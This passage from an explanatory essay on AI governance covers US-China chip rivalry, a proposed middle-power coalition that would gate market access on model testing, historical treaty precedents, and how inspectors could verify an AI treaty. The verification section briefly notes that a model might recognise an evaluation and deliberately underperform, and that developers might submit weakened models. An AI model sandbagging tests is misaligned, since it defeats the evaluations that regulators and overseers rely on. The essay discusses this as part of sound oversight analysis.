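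Competition over chips continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him room to talk, but considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Britain then takes over the G20 presidency, and Stanciuc reports that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it to broker a global AI agreement.

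### Starting with other countries' markets

Other governments could act without waiting for the United States or China. LaForge and Orr propose a coalition of middle powers that would keep untested and unaudited models out of its markets. PYMNTS notes that the members could also share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr want them to prepare a common agenda for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

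The coalition would have to agree on a single rule. Suppose a developer earns 3 units of profit a year in each of ten countries, and preparing a model for one set of tests costs it 10. If only one country required tests, the developer would withdraw its product there rather than spend 10 to keep 3. If all ten accepted the same set of tests, it would spend 10 to keep 30. If each required a different set, it would leave every market.

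This approach also makes compliance easier to check. A developer that wants to sell a model has to show that the model passed, so the coalition doesn't need the right to inspect laboratories in California or Hangzhou.

Two precedents are encouraging. From 1990, the Montreal Protocol barred members from importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a commercial reason to join. That same year, the United States decided to require double hulls on oil tankers calling at its ports, and in 1992 governments adopted a similar requirement for new tankers worldwide. But shipowners could hardly ignore the large American market, whereas the companies the AI coalition would be trying to influence may have their largest market at home.

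A closer precedent is the EU's 2012 requirement that airlines hold emissions permits for flights to and from Europe, including the parts outside European airspace. China forbade its airlines to take part without permission, and Airbus said that China was holding up aircraft orders worth billions of dollars. The US Congress passed a law allowing the government to stop American airlines from complying. The EU suspended the rule for intercontinental flights later that year. In 2016 governments agreed on a weaker global scheme, so the EU's pressure had some effect, but the EU did not get the rule it wanted.

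Retaliation over AI could be harsher. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. That August he threatened tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. A member that lost access to those chips would find it harder to build its own AI, and so harder to do without American models. If retaliation drove seven of the ten countries in the example out of the coalition, a developer would earn only 9 units of profit from the remaining three and would no longer pay 10 for the test.

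Developers may also withdraw or withhold products themselves. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after the data protection authority restricted it, and restored it about four weeks later after adding privacy information and age checks. In 2024 Meta said it would keep its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. Italy's experience suggests that a company will come back if the changes are cheap, but an expensive test might lead it to offer only an older model.

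Shutting out the newest models could also make a country less safe, because it might lose tools for finding security weaknesses before attackers do. According to EconoTimes, a Microsoft executive told the Security Council that attackers now typically need less than 24 hours to turn a newly discovered weakness into a working attack.

Market access also works poorly against models whose weights, the learned numbers that make them run, are free to download. Many leading Chinese models are released this way. A coalition could stop cloud companies from hosting an untested model and businesses from using it, but it would struggle to remove copies from private computers.

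Some middle powers have leverage over the supply of chips instead. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. Withholding equipment would affect the training of models as well as their sale, which a market rule cannot do, but it would also be far more hostile. The Netherlands and Taiwan rely heavily on American security guarantees, so they are unlikely to do this to the United States.

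### What inspectors would have to check

If the United States and China joined a treaty, each would suspect the other of training or using models in secret, so the treaty would need more than proof from sellers. Inspectors would mainly check large computing clusters, training runs, evaluation results and incident reports.

| What to check | Available methods | Readiness | Main way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
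| Large clusters | Satellite images, electricity use, chip sales, site visits | Usable now for large sites | Scatter the chips or rent them abroad |
| Training runs | Chip records compared with the developer's logs | Mostly unbuilt or untested | Use chips that inspectors don't know about |
| Evaluation results | Repeat the tests on the same model | Usable now with the developer's cooperation | Submit a different or deliberately weakened model |
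| Incident reports | Whistleblowers and reports from victims | Usable now but incomplete | Conceal incidents that no outsider noticed |

In 2024, Akash Wasil and colleagues reviewed ten verification methods for detecting secret data centres and training runs. Some, such as satellite images and financial intelligence, need little or no cooperation from the suspected country, while inspections need its consent. Others, such as chips that report their own location, depend on rules about the hardware.

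How easily inspectors can find a forbidden training run depends on its size. An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations (FLOP) per second, and developers often achieve around 40% of that in training. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP therefore takes about 290,000 chip-days. About 3,200 chips could finish it in 90 days, drawing roughly 4.5 megawatts with cooling. At MIRI's proposed limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about 320 chips drawing less than half a megawatt could finish in the same time. An ordinary commercial building could house them, and inspectors would be unlikely to identify it from satellite images. Newer chips reduce both the number of chips and the power needed.

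Counting chips would help, but the count would have to be very accurate. If a country declared five million H100s and inspectors could confirm the total only to within 1%, it could be hiding 50,000 chips, enough, if connected, to complete the 10<sup>25</sup> run in six days. The United States already has a reason to track chips because of its chip controls, but it has not been able to do so reliably. The Straits Times mentions scrutiny of alleged smuggling to China, and the new American rules on overseas data centres exist because knowing where a chip is doesn't show who is using it. Bessent said that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy while China built up its own chip industry. Sales records will become less useful as more of the world's chips come from factories that only one side can see.

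Checking what a cluster does is harder than finding it. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in 2023, in which each chip would occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the weights it was processing. The developer would keep a record of its training runs, including the data and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and repeat short stretches of training to see whether the results matched the fingerprints. A secret run would leave fingerprints that matched nothing in the developer's records.

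This method depends on chips that their owner cannot tamper with and that both governments trust, but neither government is likely to trust security features designed by the other. Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI through six largely independent approaches, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and measures that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Many of the technologies had yet to be built or thoroughly tested. If each approach had an even chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, two would catch it 75% of the time and all six more than 98%. But a hidden data centre would defeat every approach based on monitored chips at once, so inspectors would have to rely on people.

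Checking evaluation results requires less new technology. An evaluator with access to a model can repeat the developer's tests, and a digital fingerprint of the weights can show whether the developer later released the same model, though it cannot show whether the model recognised the test and underperformed. Incident reports are harder to confirm, since outsiders may never learn of an accident inside a company. The EU's experience suggests that even honest companies may not know everything their agents have done.

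The United States and China have both accepted intrusive inspections before. Both ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, and its inspectors visit private chemical plants in both countries. But the United States kept the power to refuse an inspection that threatened its national security, and it barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country. Each government would probably want similar exceptions for AI, where the most valuable secrets are much easier to copy than a chemical plant.

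The rules that are easiest to check are not always the most useful. Public releases are visible, so other governments could ask to see a released model's test certificate. Testing a model before a company uses it internally would require knowing that the model exists, and the Hugging Face break-in involved models at that stage. A ban on certain research, which MIRI also wants, would be even harder to check, because a few researchers can work on an idea with little equipment. A first agreement between the United States and China could therefore cover public releases and incident notices while their scientists developed methods for checking training. It would leave some of the worst dangers to national law, but neither government would have to rely on chips or inspectors that don't yet exist.

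### What an advisory panel can see

An advisory panel needs to verify much less, because no government has promised it anything, but it still has to learn what companies have built. The UN Scientific Panel reviews existing research and cannot demand documents or test a model that a developer withholds. Its brief on the Hugging Face break-in covered an incident that had already become public. A similar incident that a company kept secret would not appear in the panel's reports.

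Gaps of this kind do less harm to advice than to a treaty. If a developer hides a dangerous model from the panel, the next report underestimates the risk, though members can say how much they were unable to examine. A government that hides one from treaty partners that have restrained their own developers gains the lead the treaty was meant to prevent. If governments agree to share it, the panel can also use information they obtain under their own laws, such as the incident reports that New York will require from January 2027. American and Chinese cooperation would still matter, because the most advanced unreleased models are probably in those two countries.
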